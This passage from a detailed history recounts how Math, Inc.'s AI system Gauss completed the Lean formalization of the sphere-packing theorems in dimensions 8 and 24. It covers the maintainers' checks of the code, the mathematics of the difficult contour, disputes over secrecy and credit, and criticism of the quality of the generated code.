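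Companies would have to give the organizers direct access to their models. The organizers would run each model on the same text, with only the project's repository and mathlib as context, and stop it after a fixed time. They stressed that the purpose was to show how far the technology had come, not to hold a competition.

The rules would have settled the kind of question that Lean users had spent days asking Poiroux in September. Nobody outside Math, Inc. could tell how much of the formalization of the strong prime number theorem depended on Lichtman breaking down the proof, or how much computing it had taken. If the organizers ran the models, no company employee could rewrite a difficult lemma halfway through, and every model would get the same amount of time.

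Only one company was both interested and able to take part. The others the team approached said they could not give access to their models. The organizers postponed the challenge until they could find more participants, so when Gauss completed the whole proof a few weeks later, no independent test had shown what it or its rivals could do with the project's material.

### Math, Inc. goes quiet

By then the team had not heard from Math, Inc. for some time. The company had submitted only some of its autumn results as pull requests. Hariharan later told Scientific American, in *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*, that the team did not know how far the company had got or whether it was still working on the project.

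Math, Inc. had stopped sending proofs while it developed a much stronger version of Gauss. Poiroux later said that its team had been too small to do that and work on the project at the same time. The company had told Kontorovich and Tao about its strong prime number theorem result some weeks before announcing it publicly, but it gave the sphere-packing maintainers no such warning. They could plausibly assume that it had lost interest. They carried on with their volunteers and their own AI tools until 29 January 2026, when Han emailed Hariharan to suggest coffee in Pittsburgh the next day.

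## How Gauss finished the proofs, January to March 2026

On 21 January 2026 three of the maintainers gave a talk about the project at Lean Together, a meeting of Lean users. In their abstract, *Progress on the Sphere Packing Project*, Hariharan, Lee and Birkbeck (2026) said they would cover their main achievements and the remaining problems. Nine days later they learned that Gauss had solved all the problems that had kept them from completing the proof of the theorem.

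The new version of Gauss took five days to fill all the remaining gaps in the dimension-8 proof. Hariharan heard about it on 30 January, so the run must have begun by about the 25th. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* presents finishing the project as a goal the company set itself after its successes in the autumn. But Poiroux told Scientific American that the company used Viazovska's proof to test the new system, and that nobody there expected a complete formalization. Both accounts may be true if the company hoped to finish the proof eventually but not in that run.

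After Han's email of 29 January, Hariharan arranged to meet him the next morning and invited Avigad. According to the maintainers' history on the Lean community blog, Han began by saying he needed help with the 24-dimensional case. Hariharan suggested finishing dimension 8 first, and Han told him Gauss already had. Avigad seems to have heard this from Hariharan, his student, rather than from Han, since he remembers Hariharan appearing at his office door, looking pale, with the news.

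### Checking the code

The maintainers write that the news shocked them. They then began reviewing Gauss's code in a private repository. Lean had accepted the proof, but that alone does not show that a project proves what its owners claim. Tao (2026), announcing a public registry for Lean proofs in *Palomar*, writes that a reader must also confirm that nobody has added axioms and that the formal statement means the same as the informal one. The sphere-packing team had checked both points six months earlier.

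It first made sure that Gauss had not changed any of the project's definitions, since the kernel cannot detect a wrong one. If the sphere-packing constant covered only lattice packings, for example, the main theorem would look the same but would no longer rule out denser irregular arrangements.

The team also checked which axioms the proof used and found only Lean's three standard ones, which give the logic that most mathematicians work in. Anyone can add another axiom, and the kernel will accept whatever follows from it, so an axiom that asserted the main theorem would "prove" it in one line. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and a leftover `sorry` appears in that list as an extra axiom, even if it is in a minor lemma thousands of lines away.

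Metaprogramming, which is code that generates or alters other Lean code, was harder to rule out as a source of trouble. It has legitimate uses, since every tactic is a metaprogram, including the one Hariharan's group wrote for complex arithmetic. But a metaprogram can also add a theorem to Lean's records without the kernel checking it. The maintainers made what they call cursory checks for this, then brought in Renshaw, who by then worked for the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics, which Avigad directs. Renshaw inspected the code by hand and ran lean4checker, a program that runs the compiled theorems through the kernel again.

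The checks found no problems and left little reason to doubt the theorem, although they didn't require anyone to understand how Gauss had proved it. The maintainers agreed to announce the result jointly with Math, Inc.

### The awkward contour

The announcement came on 23 February, and Hariharan opened a thread for questions, *Discussion for Autoformalization* (2026), on the Lean users' chat server. Twelve minutes later Thomas Browning asked what had happened to "the annoyingly shaped contour". He had noticed that the new code no longer contained the two files where the group had left this step unproved. Mehta posted a link to Gauss's proof of the step.

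The step shows that the Fourier transform leaves the function *a* unchanged and flips the sign of *b*. In the project's code *a* is a sum of six integrals, each along one straight line in the complex plane:

| Integrals | Path |
|---|---|
| I₁ and I₂ | From −1 up to −1 + i, then across to i |
| I₃ and I₄ | From 1 up to 1 + i, then across to i |
| I₅ | From 0 up to i |
| I₆ | From i upwards without end |

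The variable x enters each integral only through the factor e^(πi‖x‖²z). In eight dimensions, the Fourier transform turns this factor into z⁻⁴·e^(πi‖x‖²(−1/z)). Substituting w = −1/z returns the exponential to its original form, and the symmetries of φ₀ turn the rest of the integrand into the corresponding part of another integral in the list. The transform should therefore swap I₁ + I₂ with I₃ + I₄, and I₅ with I₆, leaving the sum unchanged. For *b*, the same swaps happen with a minus sign.

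I₅ and I₆ are easy, because z ↦ −1/z maps the line from 0 to i onto the line from i upwards. On the other paths, the same map produces the arcs that had troubled Hariharan in his thesis. One remedy is to move the path from −1 to i onto a quarter of the unit circle before substituting. On that circle, −1/z is the mirror image of z in the vertical axis, so the substitution turns this arc into the one from 1 to i. One then has to move the new arc outwards onto the path with the corner at 1 + i.

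That region narrows to a sharp tip at 1. The integrand there contains φ₀(−1/(z − 1)), which is undefined at z = 1, so Cauchy's theorem does not apply directly. Hariharan and colleagues explain that the argument still works because the paths approach the real line vertically and the integrand vanishes as they near it.

To see why, let u = −1/(z − 1). The real part of u is 0 on the vertical line above 1 and ½ on the unit circle, so the tip of the region corresponds to a vertical strip half a unit wide that extends upward forever. As z moves into the tip, u moves up the strip, where φ₀ shrinks exponentially, as Buzzard, Mehta and Lee had shown the previous summer. One can therefore cut off the tip, apply Cauchy's theorem to the rest of the region, and move the cut toward 1, so that the integral along it tends to 0. If z instead approached 1 almost parallel to the real line, u would move sideways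 out of the strip, and φ₀ would not have to shrink.

This is a routine argument on paper, but mathlib's version of Cauchy's theorem did not cover such a region. Gauss based its proof on the Poincaré lemma, applied to what Hariharan and colleagues call a wedge set. For a function of a complex variable, the lemma means that if the function is well behaved throughout a suitable region without holes, it has an antiderivative there, so its integral between two points does not depend on the path. The proof therefore does not need the Jordan curve theorem, which Lean lacks.

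Gauss's argument covers only the contour shapes that the magic function requires. The team wants to extend it to a wider class of contours, and other projects could then use it.

### A result the theorem did not need

Gauss also proved that certain spaces of modular forms are finite-dimensional, a result the sphere-packing theorem does not use. The symmetries of a modular form come from the group of two-by-two matrices with whole-number entries and determinant 1. A "level one" form is symmetric under the whole group, while forms of other levels are symmetric only under a smaller group inside it. The project needed the dimensions of the level-one spaces, which its members had already worked out. Their blueprint also included a natural corollary for the smaller groups, which Gauss proved: if such a group has finite index, meaning that finitely many shifted copies of it fill the whole group,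 then its modular forms of any given weight make up a finite-dimensional space.

Loeffler (2026) describes both parts of the plan in *Formalizing modular forms*. The textbook proof that spaces of level-one forms are finite-dimensional counts the zeros of a form by integrating around the edge of a region. Birkbeck and Loeffler avoided contour integrals. Following a suggestion from Kontorovich, they proved that the only form of negative weight is zero. They then used a form called Δ, which has weight 12, is never zero in the upper half-plane, and has a single zero at infinity. Any form of weight k + 12 that vanishes at infinity is Δ times a form of weight k. Including forms that don't vanish at infinity adds at most one dimension, so the dimension grows by at most one each time the weight increases by 12, and it stays finite.

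Loeffler had an argument from 2010 for a smaller group. Take a form f of weight k for a group of index d. The d shifted copies of the group give d transformed versions of f, and their product is a level-one form of weight kd. Unless this product is identically zero, it vanishes at infinity to order at most kd/12, because each order of vanishing allows a division by Δ, which lowers the weight by 12, and a nonzero form can't have negative weight. So if enough of f's leading coefficients are zero, the product is zero, and f is too. Finitely many coefficients therefore determine f, so the space has finite dimension.

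Loeffler still listed this deduction as work in progress in his April 2026 slides, with only the negative-weight case formalized. Gauss's code contained a complete proof for all levels, building on the level-one result that people had proved.

Math, Inc. had deleted the corollary while shortening the code, because the proof of Viazovska's theorem doesn't depend on it. In the thread on 23 February, Birkbeck mentioned that he would like to have it in mathlib eventually, and Poiroux put it back within the hour. For a library of modular forms, the corollary's proof may be among the most useful things Gauss wrote.

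### What people supplied for dimension 8

Gauss started with about 20,000 lines of Lean that people had written, or at least reviewed and merged, and a blueprint that broke the remaining argument into small pieces. Eric Wieser, another Lean user, asked in Hariharan's thread what else people had contributed. Poiroux replied that someone had asked Gauss to move the project to a newer version of Lean, convert its files into modules, and fix the group's tactic for complex arithmetic. The company had given no mathematical hints and had not changed the blueprint. By contrast, during the work on the strong prime number theorem, people had rewritten the blueprint whenever Gauss got stuck.

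Poiroux had also merged Gauss's work with the latest version of the project, and he took the blame for some mistakes in the result. He identified the version of the repository that Gauss had started from, but would not release any record of the steps between that version and the result. Anand Rao Tadipatri had asked how long the run took and how many parallel processes it used. Poiroux answered only the first question, so the five-day figure gives only the elapsed time, and outsiders cannot work out how much computation the proof took.

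Buzzard wanted to know whether Gauss had needed any new definitions. Birkbeck thought people had written all the important ones. The pull request was about 50,000 lines, too long to read easily, so Birkbeck asked Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to list the new definitions, and it found 161. Most of those he looked at were basic, such as a name for the set of complex numbers with positive real part. Buzzard had said in September that he doubted AI systems could write definitions in the style mathlib requires. The dimension-8 run hardly tested this, because the important definitions already existed.

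The proof that Lean checked is not quite Viazovska's. The blueprint mostly follows her argument, but it uses Lee's algebraic proof of the final inequalities instead of her numerical one. Gauss may also have departed from the blueprint. Hariharan and colleagues report that there is so much code that they are still working out how closely it follows the intended route, but Lean's verification of the theorem holds whichever route Gauss took.

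The finished proof initially existed only in a pull request. On 26 February Martin Dvořák looked at the project's main branch, the official version of its code, and found that the main theorem still had `sorry` in place of a proof. He asked whether he was looking in the wrong place, and Birkbeck directed him to pull request 341.

### Dimension 24

Math, Inc. published its account of both results on 2 March. The maintainers already knew about the dimension-24 proof by then. They write that Gauss produced it while they were still checking the code for dimension 8. Han had asked for Hariharan's help with the dimension-24 case at their first meeting, but Avigad says Gauss completed it without further input from the team.

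Gauss had no blueprint for dimension 24. Math, Inc. writes that the only input was the original paper, though Gauss searched the literature by itself when needed. Poiroux told Scientific American that the company gave Gauss the paper and "nothing else". Avigad, however, writes that the 24-dimensional result builds on the 8-dimensional one. That is certainly true of the mathematics, since Cohn and colleagues describe their magic function as an analogue of Viazovska's.

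Gauss very probably reused code from the dimension-8 proof when it formalized dimension 24. The project's definitions of a packing, its density and the sphere-packing constant all take the dimension as a parameter, as does the Cohn-Elkies bound. Stating most of the new theorem only requires replacing 8 with 24 and defining the Leech lattice. Without the earlier code, Gauss would have had to build all of this again. Math, Inc. counts the two proofs as one formalization, which grew when Gauss added dimension 24. The company's claim that Gauss had only the paper therefore most likely means that nobody gave it a plan or guidance, not that it had no earlier code to use.

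Even so, Gauss did much more by itself this time. In dimension 8, Viazovska and her collaborators had spent months expanding her paper into steps small enough to formalize. In dimension 24, Gauss had to work out such steps from a paper written for experts. The paper also proves that the Leech lattice is the only periodic packing that reaches the maximum density, but Math, Inc.'s announcement mentions only that the lattice is the densest.

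Math, Inc. says Gauss took two weeks to formalize dimension 24, and EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026) gives the same figure. But Lichtman (2026), in *Scaling up autoformalization*, says Gauss did it in the week after dimension 8. He may have been thinking of the two announcements, which were exactly one week apart. Math, Inc. also describes the whole project as a three-week effort, which fits five days for dimension 8 plus two weeks for dimension 24.

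### How much code, and how much time saved

The published line counts disagree, partly because some cover one dimension and others cover both.

| Source | Dimension 8 | Dimension 24 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hariharan and colleagues | From 20,000 to 80,000, then cut to 60,000 | | |
| Loeffler | 200,000, then cut to 50,000 | | |
| Math, Inc. | 70,000 | | 500,000 at peak, then cut to about 200,000 |
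| Poiroux, in Scientific American | | About 120,000 | |
| EPFL | | Over 200,000 | |

For dimension 8, the figures from Hariharan and colleagues are the most trustworthy, because Poiroux and all four maintainers co-wrote the paper. Loeffler's figure of 200,000 lines matches Math, Inc.'s total for both dimensions, so he probably attached it to the wrong theorem. EPFL seems to have made the reverse mistake. The other figures nearly agree with Math, Inc.'s total, since 70,000 lines for dimension 8 and 120,000 for dimension 24 add up to 190,000.

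It is unclear whether dimension 8 came to 50,000, 60,000 or 70,000 lines. The 50,000 figure may include only the lines Gauss added. A pull request that added 50,000 lines and deleted 10,000 old ones would take the project from 20,000 to 60,000. Math, Inc. may have counted its 70,000 at a different stage of the tidying.

Most of the 500,000 lines at the peak must have come from dimension 24. If the dimension-8 code never exceeded 80,000 lines, the rest reached at least 420,000 before Gauss cut it to about 120,000 or 130,000. Hariharan and colleagues remark that generating the dimension-8 proof was easier than shortening it by a quarter.

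Math, Inc. uses these totals to show how quickly Gauss has improved. It lists formalizations of 3,500 lines in June 2025, 25,000 in September and about 200,000 in February 2026. It says that the largest projects by human teams rarely exceed about 500,000 lines, and that mathlib has about two million, written by more than 600 people since 2017. Lichtman speaks of an increase of three orders of magnitude in a year, but the company's list shows a factor of 57, or about 140 counting the lines that Gauss later removed. The number of lines is also a poor measure of the amount of mathematics, since Gauss removed more than half of its code and still had a complete proof.

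Time is a better measure of what Gauss achieved, but this comparison is also loose. Math, Inc. reports that the sphere-packing team expected dimension 8 to take another six months "with existing tools", though the team's own paper does not include this estimate. Six months is about 36 times as long as the five days Gauss took. By January the team's tools already included Aristotle and Claude, so the estimate presumably compares Gauss with people using other AI systems. But the team would have spent part of those six months bringing the code up to its own standards, which Gauss's code did not yet meet.

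## First responses, February and March 2026

Hariharan had more reason than most to resent what Gauss had done, but his reaction was mixed. He told Scientific American that the team was "to say the least, very surprised", and that it had put two years into its own project before Math, Inc. solved it. He also sounded resigned, saying "AI is disruptive" after mentioning that the team had meant part of the formalization to become a student's thesis.

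The quoted words may not be exactly Hariharan's. The article first appeared in German, in the magazine Spektrum der Wissenschaft, and the publisher used AI to help translate it. If he gave the interview in English, his remarks were translated into German and then back into English.

The Sphere Packing Project's maintainers write in *The Story*, their history on the Lean community blog, that it would be "a colossal understatement" to say they were shocked, and they call the result "nothing short of extraordinary". They praise the code for its scale and mathematical sophistication, though they say it isn't yet quite where they want it. They were also uneasy that a team made up largely of early-career researchers was setting a precedent for how mathematicians would work with AI companies. They hoped to keep finding common ground with Math, Inc.

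Viazovska's reaction is less clear. She co-wrote the April paper by Hariharan and colleagues, whose abstract calls the verification a "significant milestone". Poiroux, one of the people behind Gauss, is also among the paper's seven authors. By the spring, Viazovska and the team were willing to publish with Poiroux, so the collaboration had survived, but this doesn't show how she felt in January.

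### The welcome

EPFL, Viazovska's university, presented the news as a success for everyone involved and suggested that the project could mark a turning point in how mathematicians and AI systems work together. It called Gauss's role decisive but described it as help with "certain intermediate steps", although Gauss had completed every step that remained. Liam Fowl also welcomed the result in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum.

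Kit Yates, a professor of mathematical biology and public engagement at the University of Bath, called the result "a giant step forward" in a Live Science opinion piece, *AI just verified a proof*. He wrote as an outside commentator. He argued that earlier tools, from the abacus to the computer, helped mathematicians calculate, while the new ones carry out many of the routines that underlie human reasoning. He expected mathematicians to become more like builders of scientific instruments and less like lone theorists.

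Yates credited mathematicians with setting out the blueprint, shaping the overall structure and making sure the right concepts were in place. But he went too far in writing that even large teams of specialists could not have certified the proofs to this standard unaided, because Hales and his co-authors had formally verified a much more troublesome proof long before AI agents like Gauss existed. Yates also left out the months of silence before the announcement and the team's reservations about the code.

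Yates quoted two better-known mathematicians, Tao and Buzzard, in support. Both were talking about AI and Lean in general, and he reported no verdict from either on what Math, Inc. had done. Tao had told him that the immediate value of AI might be in relieving mathematicians of drudgery, such as a thousand small cases that are easy to understand but take too long to do by hand. Buzzard worried about language models that sound authoritative but get things wrong. He saw formalization as a way around this, because Lean accepts only valid proofs. But he thought AI systems didn't have the concepts they need, because formal libraries still lack most of modern mathematics.

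Yates thought the sphere-packing result suggested that the gap Buzzard described was starting to close. This is doubtful, because people had written the important definitions for dimension 8, and in late February Gauss's code was still in a pull request, outside both mathlib and the main branch of the team's own project. The result showed that an AI system could do a great deal once it had the concepts, but not that it could supply them.

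Buzzard had raised this problem a few weeks earlier, on 4 February, before the public knew about Gauss's proof, in a Lean Zulip discussion titled *sloplib* (2026). He thought most of mathlib's maintainers were "kind of horrified" at the idea of letting AI write the library, and he asked what exactly the problem was. His work on Fermat's Last Theorem needed a huge number of facts about elliptic curves, and progress was slow. He could imagine telling a carefully chosen set of AI tools to develop one well-documented part of the theory. He expected very poorly written code, with proofs about ten times longer than necessary, but still thought the idea worth discussing.

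### What Lean users asked

When the news became public on 23 February, the Lean users who replied in Hariharan's thread were mostly curious. Twelve people posted there over four days, and none accused Math, Inc. of anything. They asked about the difficult contour, the length of the run and how much humans had helped.

Wieser came closest to pressing the company. He first praised the "amazing prework" of the human contributors. When Poiroux declined to share the history of the run, Wieser explained that he only wanted to separate Gauss's work from the changes Poiroux had made while merging it. He suggested that Math, Inc. take the starting version, add all of Gauss's changes in one step, and then add Poiroux's merge in a second. This would have shown who did what without revealing how Gauss worked. Poiroux did not take up the suggestion in the thread.

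Renshaw, who had helped check the proof, hoped the project's leaders would write an analysis of Gauss's code, like the expert analyses he had enjoyed of games played by the chess program AlphaZero. He wrote that there was a lot of review and cleanup to do, but also a chance to help the world understand such a large formal proof. Bryan Wang liked the idea, but pointed out that formalization, unlike chess, is not a zero-sum game.

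Jason Reed asked whether the run had taught anyone what makes a good blueprint. Buzzard narrowed this to his question about definitions, and Birkbeck answered with the list of 161 definitions. Many of them just name a simple formula, such as an exponential inside an integral. Buzzard thought such names could make proofs harder to write, because to prove anything about one, a person has to unfold it, which means replacing the name with its formula. He allowed that they might help keep code organized.

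He then asked whether Gauss had developed an API for any of its definitions. In Lean, an API is a set of basic lemmas about a new object that lets later proofs use the object without working directly from its definition. Mathlib depends on such lemmas. Birkbeck replied that Gauss generally had not written any, though he supposed that an AI system might manage well enough without them, joking that perhaps "our future AI overlords will say API is for the weak".

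Birkbeck had found one exception, the width of a cusp. For a modular form of higher level, this is roughly how far one has to move horizontally before the form repeats. Gauss had defined the width, proved that it is positive, and proved two lemmas about shifts that leave forms unchanged. But mathlib already had a more general version, which allows matrices with real entries, while Gauss's covers only groups of matrices with whole-number entries and determinant 1. The code Birkbeck posted uses mathlib's definition and lemmas to set up Gauss's narrower ones. He concluded that current AI systems have difficulty working more generally than their immediate goal requires.

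The thread was good-natured, but Hariharan had opened it and Poiroux was answering questions in it, so people with harsher opinions may have expressed them elsewhere.

### "Drive-by proving" and the charge of secrecy

On 3 March, the day after Math, Inc. published its own account, Avigad described the episode in much angrier terms. He wrote that the company had worked with the group in November, then "suddenly went dark, choosing to work in secret". The group had not expected the company to throw computing resources at the project for a splashy result. Avigad called this "drive-by proving", a term he borrowed from Matthew Ballard, a mathematician active in the Lean community.

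Ballard was open to using AI. In Poiroux's thread about the strong prime number theorem the previous September, he had remarked on Gauss's "monster proof bodies" and asked how much computer memory one could save by training such agents to state things more abstractly. But he had also sketched a way of working with them. Experts would break a problem down and invent the structures needed to express it, and others would try to fill in the proofs. The experts would learn from the attempt, adjust the structures and begin again. Ballard thought AI could greatly speed up filling in the proofs.

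Gauss filled the remaining gaps in the dimension 8 formalization in a single run. The team received about 50,000 lines of code at once, after the last gap had closed, so it was too late to change the plan in response to what Gauss found along the way.

Both sides agree that Math, Inc. stopped communicating and then ran its new system on the project without telling the maintainers. Avigad believes the company chose to work in secret. Poiroux told Scientific American that a very small team had focused on improving the AI and, in the excitement, "didn't fully consider the consequences". He said he understood why outsiders might have thought the company had deliberately hidden its progress, and promised that it would be more careful in future.

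Some of the evidence supports Poiroux. It is unclear exactly when the run ended, but Han wrote to Hariharan at ten at night to propose coffee the next day, which suggests it had ended recently. Han told Hariharan about the proof 24 days before the public heard of it. The company then let the maintainers inspect the code and announced the result jointly with them, when it could have published at once and left them to find out from the press.

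Being short of staff explains why Math, Inc. stopped sending proofs, but not why it didn't tell Hariharan that it was still interested and planned to try the new system on his project. That message would have taken a minute to write. Math, Inc. writes that after its autumn results it set out to complete "the remainder of the project". If so, it knew that success would mean finishing work that volunteers were already doing. Even if the run was only a test, as Poiroux says, it covered every open task. Volunteers claimed tasks publicly so that two people wouldn't spend weeks on the same lemma, and this only works if everyone says what they are working on.

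The code was public, and Hariharan and Viazovska had openly invited AI companies to get involved, which the company could cite in its defense. But they gave the invitation in a talk about how to improve AI contributions to the project, and it's hard to read it as permission to finish everything without telling the maintainers.

The silence is beyond dispute, and Poiroux does not deny it, but there is much less evidence that Math, Inc. meant to deceive anyone. The maintainers had the most to complain about, yet Sphere Packing Project does not accuse the company of deception. It records only that they thought the company had lost interest, and later learned that it had been developing a more powerful Gauss. "In secret" fairly describes how the work looked to people in Pittsburgh, but Avigad's "choosing" goes further than the known facts.

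### Who would get the credit

Avigad reports that one fear among the team and its supporters was that Math, Inc. would announce the result as a success for AI alone. Gauss had depended on almost two years of planning and creative work by people, most of them early in their careers, when public credit matters a good deal. Several prominent members of the Lean community, including its maintainers, helped the project's leaders respond.

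They largely got the credit they wanted. Avigad confirms that Math, Inc. worked with the project's leaders to make sure the announcements credited the team properly. Math, Inc. begins by saying that it "helped" to verify the theorems. It names Hariharan and Viazovska as the project's founders and Birkbeck, Lee, Ma and Mehta as their collaborators, and credits them with the blueprint and an extensive codebase. At the end it thanks Avigad, Buzzard, Loeffler, Monticone and the mathlib maintainers, among others. Because the team had a say in the announcements, it is unclear how much credit the company would have given on its own.

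In the numbers it gives in the same announcement, Math, Inc. credits people less. It counts the whole formalization toward Gauss's progress, including the lines people had written, and says that "a three-week effort" can now reach a scale that used to require years. The three weeks exclude the time people had spent on the definitions and the blueprint. The comparison is fairer for dimension 24, where Gauss had no blueprint.

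Rute had anticipated this problem in September. In Poiroux's thread he noted that Math, Inc. was contrasting its three weeks on the strong prime number theorem with the 18 months the volunteers had spent on the original one. Many of the volunteers had been learning Lean as they went, so the comparison made them look slower than experts would have been. He thought it could annoy some people, especially if the mainstream news reported it. He added that he valued both the rushed approach and the careful one.

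Press coverage of the sphere-packing result didn't always keep the company's careful wording. Live Science's headline credits AI with the achievement, and the article doesn't mention the blueprint until well into the text. Scientific American introduces the result as a start-up's breakthrough, but also gives Hariharan's side and reports that not everyone was celebrating. Someone who saw only the headlines would probably not have known that a human team existed.

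### The fear that nobody would finish the job

The second fear, that Math, Inc. would declare the project "done", was the more serious one, according to Avigad. Avigad considered the formal proof on its own close to worthless, and the team still wanted code that other people could build on. AI-generated proofs tend to be wordy and narrowly focused, and the leaders worried that if the company just took the credit, nobody would have a reason to revise them.

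David Bessis, a research mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, took up the same argument a few weeks later in *The fall of the theorem economy*. He traces the problem to the way mathematicians reward one another. They credit whoever proves a theorem first and give very little credit to someone who later makes the proof clear. Math, Inc. had already received the credit for the first formalization of a Fields Medal-level theorem, so nobody would gain much by cleaning up that formalization.

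He had seen this happen on a small scale. While preparing his last invited conference talk, he thought of what he considers his best theorem and put it in a remark at the bottom of the final slide. He never wrote out a proof. He hoped a young mathematician would develop the idea, but later realized that claiming the result had removed anyone's incentive to do so.

Patrick Massot, who wrote the blueprint software, predicted in a comment that Bessis quotes that AI companies, "and especially Math Inc", would bomb the area until it became "a giant radioactive wasteland". He thought mathematicians would then never get what they had hoped for from formalization, which was to understand mathematics better and make it easier for others to learn. He strongly advised young people to work on "less shiny projects" that companies were less likely to destroy.

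Nobody could test Massot's forecast in March. The best available evidence was what had happened after Gauss formalized the strong prime number theorem, and both sides could find support in it. Kontorovich and Tao's project had grown busier rather than becoming a wasteland, but most of its volunteers had moved away from that theorem, much as Massot now advised.

The argument about incentives also depends on what people originally wanted. When Gauss finished the formalization, Hariharan lost the distinction of formalizing the proof first, though he still had what he had learned about it. Math, Inc. advertises its work as the only formalization of a Fields Medal-winning result from this century.

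The company responded to the second fear by promising to keep working with the maintainers so that the code would remain usable. It wrote in its announcement that a formal proof that compiles is "not the end of the story", and that organizing, integrating and maintaining such proofs will be harder and more important. The maintainers also insisted that the project wasn't over. In Sphere Packing Project, they call the announcement the beginning of a new phase of the collaboration and ask for volunteers to come to the weekly packathons and help edit the code.

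Because of these promises, Avigad ended his account more calmly than he had begun it, writing that the community was "cautiously optimistic". He thought it too early to tell whether the organizers were making the best of a bad situation or everyone was learning how to put AI to good mathematical use. He urged mathematicians to take charge of the technology and shape it to their own purposes rather than fight it. He also admitted that, as director of an institute that promotes these tools, he might be complicit in the disruption.

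Massot's comment spread further than Avigad's cautious optimism. On 29 May the mathematician John Baez quoted it in *AI and formalization* (2026), a discussion on the Category Theory Zulip, a chat server for another branch of mathematics. As a remedy, Baez proposed that famous and powerful mathematicians keep stressing the importance of understanding and reward the people who pursue it. This would address the problem Bessis described only if hiring and prize committees cooperated.

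A few days later, David Michael Roberts called Massot's comment "oft-quoted" on the Category Theory Zulip (2026). He was replying to someone who had been close to solving a problem when AI solved it first, and who thought the result could have helped their career. Massot had been warning about companies that formalize theorems people have already proved, but by June mathematicians were also applying his words to theorems that nobody had proved yet.

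### How many mathematicians felt this way

Observers disagreed about how strong the reaction was. Scientific American called mathematicians' response "muted", while Bessis wrote of a "massive pushback" from people who work on formal mathematics and said that the mathlib community was angry. Both may be right if they were describing different groups. Most mathematicians don't use Lean and had no particular reason to comment. Those who objected cared a great deal, and some had spent years building the libraries Gauss relied on.

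Nobody polled either group, and the published objections come from a small circle. Avigad is Hariharan's adviser and thanks him for comments on the essay, so their accounts are not independent. Ballard and Massot each made a remark that other people repeated. The maintainers thank Ballard and Avigad among their supporters. Bessis, who is outside the Lean community, was describing other people's anger. Among those who responded favorably, Yates works in a different field, and EPFL had reason to celebrate its own professor's success.

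People within the Lean community also had different views on being scooped. In September, Buzzard had said he would be elated if Math, Inc. beat him to a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But he is an established professor, and a student who was scooped might have more to lose.

Many more mathematicians later signed the Leiden Declaration, an international manifesto with guidelines for using AI ethically and transparently in mathematics. The Washington Post reported that it had more than 2,300 signatories. The declaration appeared after OpenAI announced in May that one of its models had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture, and it addressed AI in mathematics as a whole, so signing it did not imply disapproval of Gauss's work.

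## The dispute over what the finished code is worth, March to May 2026

Avigad gave the harshest verdict on the finished proof in the March essay that accused Math, Inc. of working in secret. "The formalization, on its own, is close to worthless," he wrote, because nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem. A proof that merely passes Lean's kernel gives people neither the understanding nor the library that the project's members had wanted. In the dispute that followed, the critics accepted that Lean had verified the theorem but questioned what this was worth if people could not easily read or reuse the code.

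Avigad's argument assumes that a certificate is worth about as much as the doubt it removes. Little doubt remained, though perhaps slightly more than Avigad allowed. The harmless wrong sign in Viazovska's paper showed that an error could survive publication. Lean has now ruled out an error that would have made the theorem false, though hardly anyone had expected one.

The team's April paper is milder. Hariharan and colleagues quote Avigad on the project's aims, but they start quoting him mid-sentence, just after the words "close to worthless". They write that Gauss's more direct route to the verification did not fully serve those aims, but they call the finished proof a unique achievement for both formal mathematics and machine learning. Poiroux is a co-author, so the paper was unlikely to call his company's work worthless, which makes its list of faults in the code more convincing.

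### Canonization

Avigad complained that nobody had yet done the work Kontorovich calls canonization, which turns a one-off formal proof into library mathematics. In a passage that Bessis quotes, Kontorovich described library mathematics as "general, reusable, coherent, efficient, and compatible with the rest". He added that canonization is extremely difficult and slow, and that it often changes the definitions and sometimes even the statement of the theorem.

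Gauss's proof about the quarter circle shows why. The team would like to extend it to a wider class of contours, but somebody first has to decide what counts as a contour, whether it may touch the edge of the region where the function is defined, and how the function must behave there. In Gauss's version, the contour's shape makes it approach the real line vertically. A general theorem would need an explicit condition that guarantees the same good behavior. Tidying Gauss's proof line by line would not produce that theorem, though the proof might suggest an approach.

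Canonization is also a matter of degree. In his May talk, Tao reserved "canonical-level" for proofs carefully curated for reuse, maintenance and broad application. His examples were mathlib and the books of Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians who rewrote much of mathematics in a uniform style. He called the prime number project "publication-level", meaning that people had curated it carefully but for particular applications, and that parts of it could later move into a library like mathlib. A formal proof can therefore be useful without meeting mathlib's standards. Even so, by April the sphere-packing maintainers were trying to bring Gauss's code up to that level.

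### The faults in the code

Hariharan and colleagues complain that some of Gauss's proofs ran to hundreds of lines and that others established trivial facts, such as 4 = 2 + 2, or special cases of theorems that mathlib already had. For example, mathlib can give the Fourier transform of a Gaussian (a bell-shaped function) of any width, but Gauss proved the result again for particular widths.

Gauss also introduced many small definitions that a person would usually have written straight into a proof, and gave them few or no supporting lemmas, as Birkbeck had noticed in February. It also tended to write out recurring arguments again, where a person would often have turned them into lemmas. If a change in mathlib breaks such an argument, somebody has to repair every copy.

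People also repeat code, as Hariharan did in his files for the six integrals, but he did so on purpose and knew which lines differed from one file to the next. Anyone who wants to merge the code Gauss repeated has to find it first.

Cleaning up the code turned out to be harder than the formalization. Hariharan and colleagues give no hours or computing costs for either job, so the difference is hard to measure. They conclude that the next challenge for autoformalization is producing high-quality, reusable code, more than producing proofs that pass Lean's checks.

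Most of these faults were predictable. In the Lean Zulip thread of 4 February about letting AI write a library, Buzzard had expected overlong proofs, unnecessary definitions without supporting lemmas, lemmas that belong inside other proofs, and code that would be hard to maintain. He was writing about AI systems in general, and his questions in Hariharan's thread three weeks later suggest that he had not yet studied Gauss's code. In September, Lean users had made similar complaints about Gauss's code for the strong prime number theorem. The sphere-packing code was unusual only in its size and the fame of the theorem.

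Justin Asher, another participant in the February thread, offered an explanation. He had noticed that AI systems tend to write Lean code to prove one main result, rather than to produce intermediate results that are useful elsewhere. Math, Inc. ran Gauss on the dimension-8 proof until no `sorry` was left, a test that does not measure whether other projects could reuse the lemmas.

### Bessis's case against the "blob"

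Bessis argues that even a correct proof adds nothing to shared mathematics if people cannot understand it. Mathlib gives its users a clean interface of well-chosen definitions and lemmas, and he thinks no AI system could have formalized anything without it. He writes that Gauss's code has no intelligible interface of its own and asks who would merge a "200,000-line unaudited vibe-coded blob" into the library.

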